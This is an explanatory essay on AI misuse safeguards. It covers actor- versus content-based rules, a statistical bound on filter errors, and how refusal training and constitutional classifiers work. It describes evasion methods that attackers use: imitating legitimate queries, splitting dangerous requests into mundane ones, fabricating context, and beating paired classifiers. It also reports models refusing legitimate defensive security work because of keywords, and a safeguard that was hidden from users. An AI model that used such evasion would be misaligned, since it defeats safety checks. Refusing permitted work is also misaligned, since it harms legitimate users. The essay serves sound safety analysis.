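# Actor-Targeted and Artifact-Targeted AI Safeguards: What Each Can Guarantee and Where Each Fails

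## What is the difference between a safeguard aimed at an actor and one aimed at an artifact?

AI safeguards are the measures that developers, cloud companies and governments use to stop AI systems from helping people do serious harm. An *actor-targeted safeguard* is one whose decision depends on who is acting, which may be a person, an account, a company or a state. For example, a provider might check a customer's identity before selling access, or a government might forbid exporters to ship advanced chips to a particular firm. An *artifact-targeted safeguard* is one whose decision depends on the content itself, which may be a request, an output, a file or a whole model. A model might decline to answer a question, for instance, or a filter might cut off an answer halfway. Many measures use both kinds of information, and a few that look like one kind are actually the other.

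Suppose a chatbot is asked which parts of a virus's surface protein antibodies recognise, and how those parts tend to change as the virus evolves. A vaccine researcher asks because a vaccine has to prepare the immune system for the variants that will circulate. Someone planning an attack could ask, in exactly the same words, in the hope of finding a virus that existing immunity does not stop. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, gives nearly the same example, and says that detailed help with virology could speed up vaccine research or weapons work "depending on who is using it and why". Such content is *dual-use*, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes. The researcher is a *legitimate holder*, someone with a lawful and beneficial reason to have or request content that others could misuse. A safeguard that depends on the words alone must give both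 senders the same answer, which will be wrong for one of them. If it also has accurate information about the sender, it can treat them differently.

### The path of a request

Most people use the strongest models as hosted services, sending text over the internet to a model on the provider's computers and getting text back. Each request comes from an account, which has at least an email address and a history, and often a payment card. Before the model responds, the request may be scored by a *classifier*, a separate automated system that labels requests or outputs and can block them. The model then answers or gives a *refusal*, its own trained decision not to answer. Another classifier may check the output as it appears. Afterwards, the provider's staff and software can review the logs to see what the account has done over weeks.

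All of this depends on computing power from specialised chips in data centres, which the provider owns or rents from a cloud company. *Mapping AI Policy* divides the chain into seven groups: chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, companies that build applications, enabling platforms and end users. One firm can belong to several groups (Google is a cloud provider, a data supplier, a developer and an application company). A firm's place in the chain limits what its safeguards can depend on. A chip maker never receives the question about surface proteins, so any rule it applies has to work from information about the chip and the buyer. This is why the primer calls controls at the chip end blunt, since a limit on chip sales slows both medical research and weapons research.

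Some developers also publish *open weights*, model parameters that anyone can download and run without the developer's service. People who run a model this way don't need an account with the developer, and the developer's classifiers don't screen their use. Of the safeguards just described, only the trained refusals are included in the download.

### A test for sorting

The test is to ask what would have to change for the decision to change. Keep the request fixed and swap the sender. Then keep the sender fixed and swap the request. Write *x* for the content, *a* for whatever the decision-maker has on record about the actor, and *d* for the decision, which in the simplest case is either "allow" or "block". There are three possible results:

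- **d(x), content only.** Swapping the sender never matters: d(x, a) = d(x, a′) for any two actors a and a′. A keyword filter works this way.
- **d(a), actor only.** Swapping the content never matters: d(x, a) = d(x′, a) for any two pieces of content x and x′. A suspended account gets no answer about viruses and none about cake recipes either.
- **d(x, a), both.** Some swap of sender matters and some swap of content matters too. A provider that answers detailed virology questions only for verified laboratories applies a rule of this kind.

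*a* stands for the record, not the person behind it. If a thief logs in with a researcher's password, *a* stays the same and so does the decision. Similarly, *x* covers only the content that reaches the safeguard, not what the user plans to do with the answer or has open in another window. Many failures of both kinds of safeguard come from what *a* or *x* leaves out.

The test is separate from the question of where a measure runs. A classifier runs outside the model and a refusal happens inside it, but both usually belong under d(x). An outsider can try the test on a live service by sending the same prompt from two accounts, though model answers vary between runs, so a single pair of replies is weak evidence.

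| Measure | Information observed | Who applies it | When | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The conversation so far | The model, as its developer trained it | While answering | d(x) |
| Classifier | Text of the request or output | Model provider | Before or during the answer | d(x) |
| Watermark check | Hidden signal in an output | Platform, reader or developer | After the output circulates | d(x) |
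| Training-compute threshold | Computing operations used to train a model | Regulator | Usually before release | d(x), where x is a model |
| Know-your-customer check (KYC) | Identity, sometimes purpose | Cloud or model provider | Before or during service | d(a) |
| Account monitoring and suspension | An account's history | Model provider | After a run of requests | d(a) |
| Restricted-party list | Names and addresses of the parties to a sale | Government, through exporters | Before shipment | Mostly d(a) |
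| List-based export control | Technical class of the item, destination country | Government, through exporters | Before shipment | d(x, a), where a is only a country |
| Age prediction | Account signals, then the request | Model provider | Continuously | d(x, a) |
| Trusted access | Verified status, then the request | Model provider | At enrolment, then at each request | d(x, a) |

Account monitoring is aimed at the actor because it uses past requests to judge the account, even though that history consists largely of content. Once a provider has suspended an account, the content of a new request doesn't change the outcome.

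### Four cases that are hard to place

Age prediction in ChatGPT also turns content into a fact about a person, which it then uses to decide how to handle new content. OpenAI began the rollout in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account likely belongs to someone under 18 from the account's age, the hours when its owner is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user talks about. The provider computes an estimate â from past requests and other signals, then applies d(x, â) to the next request. If the estimate is "under 18", ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence and romantic role play, but handles a homework question as before. Swapping either the content or the actor can change the outcome, so the rule depends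 on both.

OpenAI had explained in an earlier post on teen safety that it wanted the model to help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but also wanted stronger protection for teenagers, so it first had to separate the two groups. By August 2026 it was moving every minor it could detect into a separate version, which *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) described as free of romantic language and implied feelings.

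The weak point is the age estimate, â, which can override the birth date a user typed in. When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it defaults to the more restricted version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had been placed in teen mode. A misclassified adult can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification firm, after which OpenAI stops predicting that account's age. The rule is still d(x, a), but the evidence for *a* now comes from a check on the person's face or papers instead of a guess from behaviour.

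A role that the user merely claims belongs to *x*, though people mistake it for part of *a*. Suppose the question about surface proteins begins with "I am a virologist at a university", and the model answers more fully as a result. Anyone can type that sentence, and if the attacker copies it, the model receives exactly the text that the virologist sent. The claim may carry some information, since many of the people who write it are presumably telling the truth, but it gives almost no protection against a determined liar. It becomes part of *a* only when the provider ties it to something outside the text, such as an employer's confirmation. This is the idea behind trusted access programmes, where verified users face looser content restrictions.

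A safeguard can fall between these two types. For example, a company that sells software to hospitals can build its product on another company's model and state in its standing instructions to the model that all users are clinicians. If the model gives those instructions more weight than a claim in a user's own message, its decision depends on an actor, the software company. The model's provider has an account and a contract for that company but not for the clinician.

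The third case is an export rule that names a product and bars certain people from using it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department directed the AI developer Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, wherever those people were, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. The department ended the measure on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. The order did not cover older models or American citizens, so as written it was a d(x, a) rule, which depends on both the artifact and the actor. Anthropic responded by removing both models for everyone, so users faced a d(x) rule, which depends only on the artifact.

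A watermark is a hidden statistical or visual signal in an output showing that a particular system made it. It identifies the model, and through the model its developer, who is usually not the person who made a deceptive image. Two users who generate the same picture get the same mark, and a platform that labels marked pictures will label both, so an ordinary watermark is artifact-targeted. If a developer instead embedded an account number in each output, the signal would lead back to a user, and a decision based on it could be actor-targeted. California's AI Transparency Act, which *Mapping AI Policy* describes as requiring developers to enable watermarking and records of content's origin, concerns what the content shows, so it is artifact-targeted too.

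### Protecting the target, and why safety may not be a property of a model

A third class of measures depends on neither *x* nor *a*, and instead protects the target or its surroundings. A hospital that patches its software becomes harder to break into, whoever attacks it and whatever tool wrote the attack. Better ventilation slows an airborne disease wherever the disease came from. *Mapping AI Policy* describes the choice between restricting attackers and protecting targets as one between defanging the wolves and armouring the sheep, images made popular by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. The primer recommends protecting targets where possible, because restrictions on attackers are hard to enforce, tend to concentrate power and can take useful capabilities away from everyone else. It accepts that some harms can only be addressed by restricting attackers, since nobody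 has a defence against nuclear weapons comparable to a software patch.

Screening of physical supplies also belongs here, though its classification depends on which system is being considered. A company that makes DNA to order can compare the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Relative to the chatbot, this is a downstream protection that works whether or not the buyer used AI, but for the DNA company it is a d(x, a) rule, where *x* is the order and *a* is the buyer.

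In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for putting most of the effort outside the model. Their argument about misuse is roughly that whether an output does harm depends on the context in which someone uses it, and an adversary can withhold that context from the model. They conclude that the model lacks the information it would need to decide correctly, and that no improvement in its training can supply it.

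Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks the recipient into opening a malicious link or attachment. Such an email may say that a project deadline is close and that the recipient should open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model that wrote the email never had access to it. A model could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, including marketing. Disinformation works similarly. A model that never wrote a false sentence could still summarise true news stories for a propagandist, who could add the misleading frame afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. The attacker can do all this without a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its refusals or classifiers.

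Their biology example is somewhat weaker than the other two. It assumes that information about creating pathogens is already on the internet, but a model much stronger than those of early 2024 could offer help that no web page does. The point about context still holds, because most of the questions a would-be attacker needs to ask concern ordinary laboratory work.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Sexual material depicting children is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model can properly refuse it based on content alone, and they say the same of copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader objected, because the model cannot tell whether the person depicted consented. They say a blanket refusal to make nude images can still be sensible because it burdens legitimate users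 much less than a blanket refusal to write emails would. There are therefore two different reasons to trust a d(x) rule. Either the content alone is enough to justify refusal, or it isn't and people accept the false blocks, which are legitimate requests that the safeguard stops.

A published reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that the claim is too broad. It holds that some interventions make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements for or against either do not help. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor had already granted exceptions and said that aligning models is not useless. The contextual view is also the older one in engineering. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineers assess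 a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, whereas work on the largest AI models typically considers dangers beyond any specific application.

For sorting safeguards, the argument is narrower than its slogan suggests. It counts only against relying on d(x) when *x* is just what the model receives. A provider's classifier has the same problem even though it sits outside the model, because it too receives the phishing email without the attachment. Account monitoring largely avoids the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor expect retrospective detection to be far easier than building safety into a model, since an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account and sometimes at the finished attack. Their advice to defend "outside the model" therefore covers two different things, judging accounts and hardening targets, and someone could accept either without the other.

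### Older versions of the same distinction

Export control law has long used a similar split. The US Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad, include a list that sorts goods, software and technology into numbered technical classes. An item's class and destination country determine whether a shipment needs a licence under the list, so even the "list-based" half of the system includes a very coarse test of the actor.

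The other half starts from the parties. The US government publishes lists of people, organisations and addresses, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* explains that restrictions on them can cover every item under the regulations, including items that would otherwise need no licence. Officials call such rules catch-all controls. The best-known list, the Entity List, names parties that the government reasonably believes are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. The mix can vary within a single programme. Tongele, Johnson and colleagues explain in *EAR Part 744* that the controls on military end users cover all items for Russia and Belarus, but generally only specified items for China and four other countries. For a buyer that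 counts as a military end user, the Russian rule is close to d(a) and the Chinese one is d(x, a).

The ways the export system handles doubt and purpose carry over to AI almost unchanged. When officials cannot confirm a party's good faith, they can place it on the Unverified List, and exporters may not use licence exceptions for it. Similarly, ChatGPT uses its teen settings when OpenAI is unsure of a user's age. The end-use rules require a licence for any item that the exporter knows will be used to make chemical or biological weapons. Purpose is hard to represent in the notation because the same laboratory can have a good reason for one order and a bad reason for the next. In practice a decision-maker has only evidence of purpose, such as a declaration or a contract, and that evidence goes into *a* when it has a source beyond the text of the request.

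Financial regulators make a similar distinction between activity-based and entity-based rules. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022) criticizes the loose use of these terms and proposes classifying each measure by what it constrains. An activity-based rule constrains one activity and is calibrated to that activity alone, such as an operating standard for payments that ignores whatever else the payment firm does. An entity-based rule constrains a combination of activities inside one firm, such as a minimum ratio of capital to a bank's risk-weighted assets. The paper counts the countercyclical capital buffer as entity-based, although it sounds activity-based because it rises and falls with lending across the whole economy, since how tightly it binds depends on the bank's overall balance sheet.

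The analogy is imperfect, because bank regulators mostly worry about firms that fail, while AI safeguards are mostly concerned with people who mean harm. But entity-based rules exist because some dangers arise only from a combination of activities, and inspecting each activity separately will not find them. Similarly, forty questions from one account may each be innocuous but together suggest a worrying project. A provider can notice this without learning the account holder's name, which the word "identity" obscures.

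*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) applies the financial pair to AI law. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a d(x) rule in which *x* is a model. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many leading ones in coding and mathematics and that almost certainly fell below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base legal duties on a developer's characteristics, such as its yearly spending on AI research, which makes the rule d(a) with a company as the actor. Such a law could require the company to run classifiers on everything its customers type. It would then be actor-targeted towards the developer and artifact-targeted towards the vaccine researcher, so the label is informative only if we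 also specify whose conduct the decision is about.

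## Why must a rule that sees only content misjudge some people?

When a vaccine researcher and an attacker ask about a virus's surface proteins in the same words, any d(x) rule gives them the same decision. The general argument is short:

1. Some legitimate holders and some attackers need the same content.
2. A content-only rule treats identical content identically.
3. For that content, therefore, the rule must block legitimate holders or admit attackers.

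Step 2 is the definition of d(x), except that "identically" means with the same probability, because models and classifiers can behave randomly. A rule that blocks a question half the time blocks, on average, half of the researchers and half of the attackers who send it. Giving a partial answer doesn't solve the problem, because both groups get the same one. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject step 1, which is an empirical claim about who asks for what.

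Cybersecurity provides plenty of evidence for step 1. *Navigating Dual-Use*, an article on refusal policy by the security company Irregular, gives the examples of Wireshark, which records network traffic, and Metasploit, which runs known attacks against a system. Defenders and attackers both use these tools regularly, and often only the operator's intention differs. Irregular concludes that any refusal policy will block some legitimate requests and allow some harmful ones. In biology, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the surface-protein question as the same kind of case.

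### How large the errors must be

The argument so far shows that errors will occur, but not how many. Let the false-block rate α be the share of legitimate requests that a rule blocks, and the miss rate β the share of malicious requests that it lets through. Let P_L(x) and P_M(x) be the fractions of legitimate and malicious requests, respectively, whose content is x.

The two errors depend on how much these distributions overlap. Statisticians measure this with the *total variation distance*, or TV. For any set of possible requests, there may be a gap between the share of malicious requests that fall in the set and the share of legitimate requests that do. TV is the largest such gap across all sets. It is 0 if both groups send exactly the same mix of content and 1 if they never send the same thing. On a chart of both distributions, the area that lies under both curves is 1 − TV.

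Now let φ(x) be the probability that the rule blocks content x. The two error rates are

α = Σ φ(x) P_L(x)

β = 1 − Σ φ(x) P_M(x)

and adding them gives

α + β = 1 − Σ φ(x) [P_M(x) − P_L(x)].

To make the total error small, the rule has to make the last sum as large as possible. It does this by always blocking content that malicious users send more often than legitimate users do, where the bracket is positive, and never blocking anything else. The sum then equals the total amount by which P_M exceeds P_L, which is exactly TV. No other rule can do better, so for every content-only rule

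**α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P_L, P_M).**

This is a standard result about telling two distributions apart and is not specific to AI. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (2012) states it as an equality for the best possible test, which compares how likely the observation is under each distribution. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) reach the same conclusion as the three-step argument, that any test must sometimes err unless the two distributions have essentially no overlap.

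### An invented example

Suppose that a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, and that TV is 0.9. These numbers are made up. With this TV, malicious and benign requests are quite easy to tell apart. If a request were drawn with even odds of being malicious, the best guesser would be right 95% of the time, by an identity in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014).

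The provider wants to stop 99% of the malicious requests, so β is 0.01. The bound then gives α ≥ 1 − 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.09. To stop 99 malicious requests, the provider must block at least 9% of the 999,900 legitimate ones, or about 90,000. Even in this best case, only about one blocked request in 910 is malicious.

| TV | Smallest possible false-block rate when stopping 99% of malicious requests | Legitimate requests blocked, out of 999,900 |
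|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.95 | 4% | about 40,000 |
| 0.9 | 9% | about 90,000 |
| 0.5 | 49% | about 490,000 |
| 0 | 99% | about 990,000 |

When the total variation distance (TV) between the content attackers send and the content legitimate users send is 0, the content carries no information about whether a sender is an attacker. A rule that sees only content and stops 99% of attackers must then also stop 99% of legitimate users.

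The bound concerns rates, so it doesn't depend on the number of attackers, but that number matters a great deal when deciding whether to block. Suppose a piece of content makes up ten times as large a share of malicious users' requests as of legitimate users' requests. If 100 in every million requests come from malicious users, only about one in 1,000 requests for that content is malicious. Blocking it makes sense only if allowing a malicious request does at least 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one. That might be a reasonable judgement for help with a pandemic virus, but it would be absurd for marketing emails.

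The figure of 90,000 is a minimum, and the real number could be much higher. As *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (2026) points out, total variation arguments constrain only the sum of the two errors, not each error separately. If the provider tolerated a 10% miss rate, for instance, the bound would no longer require any false blocks, though a rule with no false blocks might still not exist.

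### Errors that a better classifier can remove

A real classifier usually does worse than the bound. Its total error can be written as

α + β = (1 − TV) + e,

where e is zero or more. The excess, e, comes from the classifier's own mistakes, such as misreading a question or reacting to a frightening word. Better training can reduce it. The term 1 − TV comes from real overlap between what the two groups send, and no amount of training on the same content will reduce it. Changing the classifier's threshold (how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it) merely exchanges false blocks for misses.

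*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) documents errors that look removable. It tested language models on 2,390 real examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect networks from attack. The models refused requests containing security-sensitive keywords at 2.72 times the rate of equivalent requests in neutral words. Refusal rates were highest for system hardening (43.8%), which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them, and malware analysis (34.3%).

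Since the meaning was the same, most of that difference probably belongs in e. The comparison doesn't quite prove this, because all the requests came from defenders, so the figures measure only false blocks. Careless attackers may use the alarming words more often, and a model that ignored those words would then miss a few more attackers. But any attacker who notices the pattern can easily rephrase, so the keywords can't be of much use as evidence for long.

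It is hard to tell from outside how much of a classifier's error is removable. To measure TV, a provider would need to know which of its users meant harm, and it rarely does. Developers can instead test a classifier on prompts labelled harmful or harmless. But if the labels come from reading the prompts, they depend only on x, and a perfect classifier would make no errors on the test however much the prompts of real attackers and researchers overlap. An excellent score therefore shows that e is small on those prompts but does not measure the overlap.

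*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, under a cryptographic assumption, an attacker can disguise some harmful prompts so well that no sufficiently fast filter can distinguish them from innocent ones.

### Attackers can increase the overlap

The bound treats P_M as fixed, but attackers choose what they send. An attacker who knows that a filter stops unusual questions has an incentive to ask ordinary ones. *A Finite Block Length Achievability Bound for Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2018) studies the same problem from the sender's side in covert radio communication. The sender tries to force α + β close to 1, so that the listener's best test for a hidden transmission is hardly better than a blind guess.

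Suppose that a fraction m of malicious requests imitate legitimate ones perfectly, meaning that they follow P_L exactly, while the rest follow some other distribution Q. Then P_M = m P_L + (1 − m) Q, and

TV(P_L, P_M) = (1 − m) TV(P_L, Q).

If half of the attackers learn to imitate legitimate users perfectly, the total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' content falls by half. The rule blocks a perfect imitator with probability α, the same as a legitimate user. If a fraction m of attackers are perfect imitators, they alone contribute m(1 − α) to the miss rate β. Therefore β ≥ m(1 − α), which gives α ≥ 1 − β/m.

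In the invented example, the number of legitimate requests a filter must block to stop 99% of malicious ones depends on which group contains the lookalikes, even if the TV is 0.9 either way. Suppose 10 of the 100 malicious requests are perfect imitations of legitimate ones, and the other 90 look like nothing a legitimate user would send. A filter can stop those 90 without blocking any legitimate requests. To stop 99, it must also catch nine of the ten imitations, which requires blocking 90% of legitimate requests, or about 900,000. Suppose instead that a tenth of legitimate requests look just like the malicious ones and the rest look quite different. Stopping 99% of malicious requests then requires blocking about 9.9% of legitimate requests.

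Attackers who imitate well are likely to be more skilled than those who don't. The miss rate β counts every request equally, however much damage it could do, so a filter that misses only 1% of harmful requests could still let through most of the danger.

Imitation has a limit, though, because the attacker still needs a useful answer and can safely copy only questions that legitimate users ask. If the attack depends on something no legitimate user wants, the attacker must eventually ask for it and stand out. The usual way around this is to break the request up. Wybitul gives the example of someone who wants to know how to modify a virus so that it avoids immune detection. A system would refuse that question but may well answer a series of mundane ones that together cover the same information, including the one about surface proteins. How far imitation can go therefore depends on whether the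 dangerous project divides into ordinary parts, and Wybitul concedes that some harmful applications might not divide neatly.

### Can the conversation supply the missing context?

One reply is that requests usually come with context. A researcher's earlier messages may include a draft grant application or a discussion of a failed experiment, and a model that reads them should be able to judge the request better.

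If a rule reads the whole conversation, x becomes that conversation, and the bound applies just as it did to single questions. For a given set of users, the extra text cannot lower TV, because a rule can ignore what it doesn't need. Reading the conversation will therefore help against people who state their plans openly or don't bother to hide them.

Seeing the rest of a chat helps much less against people who prepare. Wybitul objects that they can fabricate it as easily as a job title. Once attackers routinely do so, the extra text stops separating the two groups, and TV falls back towards its old value.

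Models may already discount what users say about themselves, perhaps too heavily. *Defensive Refusal Bias* found that defenders who explicitly said they were authorised to do the task were refused more often than those who didn't. It suggests that the models treated the justification as a sign of an attack. That inference would be sensible if liars claimed authority more often than honest people do, but for these users it added to the false blocks.

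A large private codebase or months of consistent laboratory data would take a lot of work to fake, so such context should count for more than a user's claim about their job. But stolen code looks the same as the user's own, and language models have made plausible documents easy to produce. Wybitul therefore proposes giving such answers only to verified users.

### What if nobody has a good reason to hold the content?

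The argument fails for content that only wrongdoers want. Such content has no legitimate holders to block wrongly, so a content-only rule could in principle be perfect. Sexual images of children are the obvious candidate, and Narayanan and Kapoor treated them as an exception for this reason. Two cases show how far the exception extends.

The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes a San Francisco father, identified only as Mark, who photographed his son's swollen genitals in February 2021 because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. The doctor used them to diagnose the problem and prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone had also copied the photographs to Google's servers, where a classifier built to recognise new abuse images flagged them. Two days after he took them, Google disabled his account. He lost his emails, contacts,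 stored photographs and phone number, since Google also ran his phone plan.

Google reported Mark, and the San Francisco police got a warrant for everything in his account. Their investigator concluded that "no crime occurred". Mark sent Google the police report, but Google would not restore the account. Much the same happened to a father in Houston that week. Police there cleared him after he showed a detective his messages with the paediatrician, but he didn't get his account back either.

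Innocent and forbidden pictures can overlap in x even when the forbidden category has no legitimate holders, as with child abuse images. A filter has access only to a picture's pixels, not its legal category, and an abuser could take a picture with the same pixels as an innocent one. The reporter saw Mark's photographs and found the decision to flag them understandable because they were explicit. Kate Klonick, a law professor, told The New York Times that it is hard to account for what is "invisible in a photo", such as the intentions of the person who took it.

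The mistake in Mark's case was unavoidable only for a rule that looked at the images alone. Google had far more than the photographs, and the police cleared him using material Google held. Google also said that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness, and that a later search of the account had turned up a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video but thought it sounded like an innocent family morning. A human reviewer who gets more pictures but no reliable account of the circumstances still has the same problem. Google's current appeals process partly addresses this. According to Google's help page, a user can appeal twice and supply more information the second time.

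Matching known images is a different task from judging new ones. Google says in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* that comparing uploads with confirmed abuse images keeps its false positive rate "incredibly low". That is plausible, since a family photograph will rarely match an image that investigators have confirmed as abuse. But the campaign group EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation) cites less reassuring figures from LinkedIn, which reported 75 accounts to European authorities in the second half of 2021 over files that matched known material. Manual review confirmed only 31 of the cases. Checking the matches before reporting anyone should remove most errors of this sort.

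The second case concerns material that does fall in the forbidden category. Under UK law it is a crime to make or possess child abuse images, including AI-generated ones. The law was meant to stop these images, but it also stopped developers from testing a model's safeguards by trying to generate them. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the government's AI Security Institute, says that most companies had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods" instead.

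On 12 November 2025, the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) proposed letting ministers designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and gets them removed, as authorised testers. The power is now in section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026. It lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they test whether a technology can create prohibited material, or investigate whether someone built it for that purpose. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation and make it a crime to break them. The power also covers extreme pornography and some offences involving intimate images of adults.

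The section does not exempt anyone by itself. Regulations must also be in place, and a tester must be authorised under them, either personally or through an organisation. AISI expects only a small number of organisations to qualify.

Some organisations had legitimate reasons to hold this material before testers did, so AISI's description of it as previously illegal "in all contexts" is a little too strong. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet mentions existing defences for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the communications regulator. Somebody also has to hold the material in order to recognise it, and the factsheet describes a Home Office database of millions of files from police investigations, which border officers can use to check a traveller's phone for known images.

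Step 1 of the argument is true even here, but it matters little for a public chatbot. The legitimate holders are few, ministers or statutes can name them, and they can do their work without asking a public service for the images. P_L on such a service contains almost none of this content, so a rule that blocks all of it has a false-block rate close to zero. The surface-protein question is different because students and researchers worldwide have legitimate reasons to ask it, and many of them use the public service.

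## What can classifiers and refusals guarantee, and whom do they block?

Refusals and classifiers are the content-only safeguards that most chatbot users encounter. The error bound shows that they must make mistakes wherever attackers and legitimate users ask for the same things, but it doesn't show how many mistakes they make in practice or who suffers as a result. Much of the public evidence concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 and whose safeguards it has revised several times since.

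### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to continue all kinds of text, including text about weapons and break-ins. At that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse. The developer then trains it on example conversations in which the assistant declines dangerous requests. Next, the model writes several replies to the same prompt, people or another model pick the better one, and training makes similar replies more likely. After many such comparisons, the model declines requests that resemble the ones it learned to decline.

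This process doesn't produce a rule that anyone can look up, and it leaves the model's knowledge in place. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* cites a 2024 finding that one common training method steers a model around harmful replies without removing what it learned earlier. It also cites a finding that safety training often changes mainly the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer. Both findings may help explain why unusual prompts can still bring the knowledge out. Developers therefore add a second system that doesn't rely on the main model's decision.

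### How a classifier decides

Anthropic's version is called a constitutional classifier, after the "constitution", or written list of rules, that it starts from. Building and running one takes five steps:

1. Staff write rules in ordinary language about which content to block and which to allow.
2. A language model generates training conversations on both sides of the line.
3. The developer trains a smaller language model on these conversations to estimate how likely a new one is to break the rules.
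4. The developer sets the threshold.
5. In service, the classifier scores each request, and usually the answer too as it appears. If the score passes the threshold, the system cuts the answer off and either refuses or hands the request to a weaker model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) set the threshold for its first systems so that the classifiers refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This fixes the rate of false blocks on ordinary chat in advance, but not the miss rate. To estimate the miss rate roughly, the developer has to hire red-teamers, people who attack the system on purpose.

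The first generation of these systems used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. Attackers got past this pair with exchanges in which neither half looked harmful alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request that produced it. This used about 50% more computing power than the pair, so they added a first-stage classifier that needs less. It reads all traffic and passes about 10% to the exchange classifier, and only the exchange classifier can block an answer. The first stage can be set to flag harmless exchanges more often, since its false alarms use some computing time but don't stop anyone's answer.

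Their final design gets cheaper still by using a *linear probe* as the first stage. While the main model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations at every token. The probe turns these into a probability of harm,

p = σ(W·ψ + b),

where ψ is the list of activations, W and b are learned weights, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. During training, the researchers average the score over a run of neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word does not condemn a whole answer. The probe adds almost no cost because the main model has already done most of the work.

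### The published figures

Cunningham and colleagues asked red-teamers to find a single attack that would make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions and they scored each of those answers as at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

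| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage system, before probes | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |

The newer systems did about twice as well, but the counts were only two and five, so much of the difference could be due to luck. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, which used probes, no attack got all eight answers in detail comparable to an undefended model's.

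In a trial, the final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic, or 1 in 2,000. For comparison, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. If nearly all traffic is legitimate, 0.05% is roughly a ceiling on the average false-block rate across all users. The rate for a particular group could be far higher. If one user in 10,000 were a virologist, blocking everything virologists asked would barely change the average.

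The rate is low partly because these classifiers targeted only help with weapons of mass destruction, which few people ask about. The Fable 5 classifiers cover much more.

### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, and as Claude Fable 5, which was available to everyone. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier fired in one of Anthropic's own apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the app notified the user. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they had turned on this fallback.

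The fallback makes a false block less harmful. A student whose homework question triggers the biology classifier still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, perhaps one just as good. The fallback also limits what a correct block achieves, because an attacker still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 will give.

Another safeguard, aimed at requests about developing frontier language models, was at first invisible to the people it affected. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. It also said that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. A hidden block is worse for legitimate users than a visible one, because users who don't know that a safeguard interfered can't rephrase, appeal, or count how often it happens.

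### Four classes of cyber request

After Fable 5 returned from its suspension in July, Anthropic published the categories that its cyber classifiers are supposed to tell apart.

| Class | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
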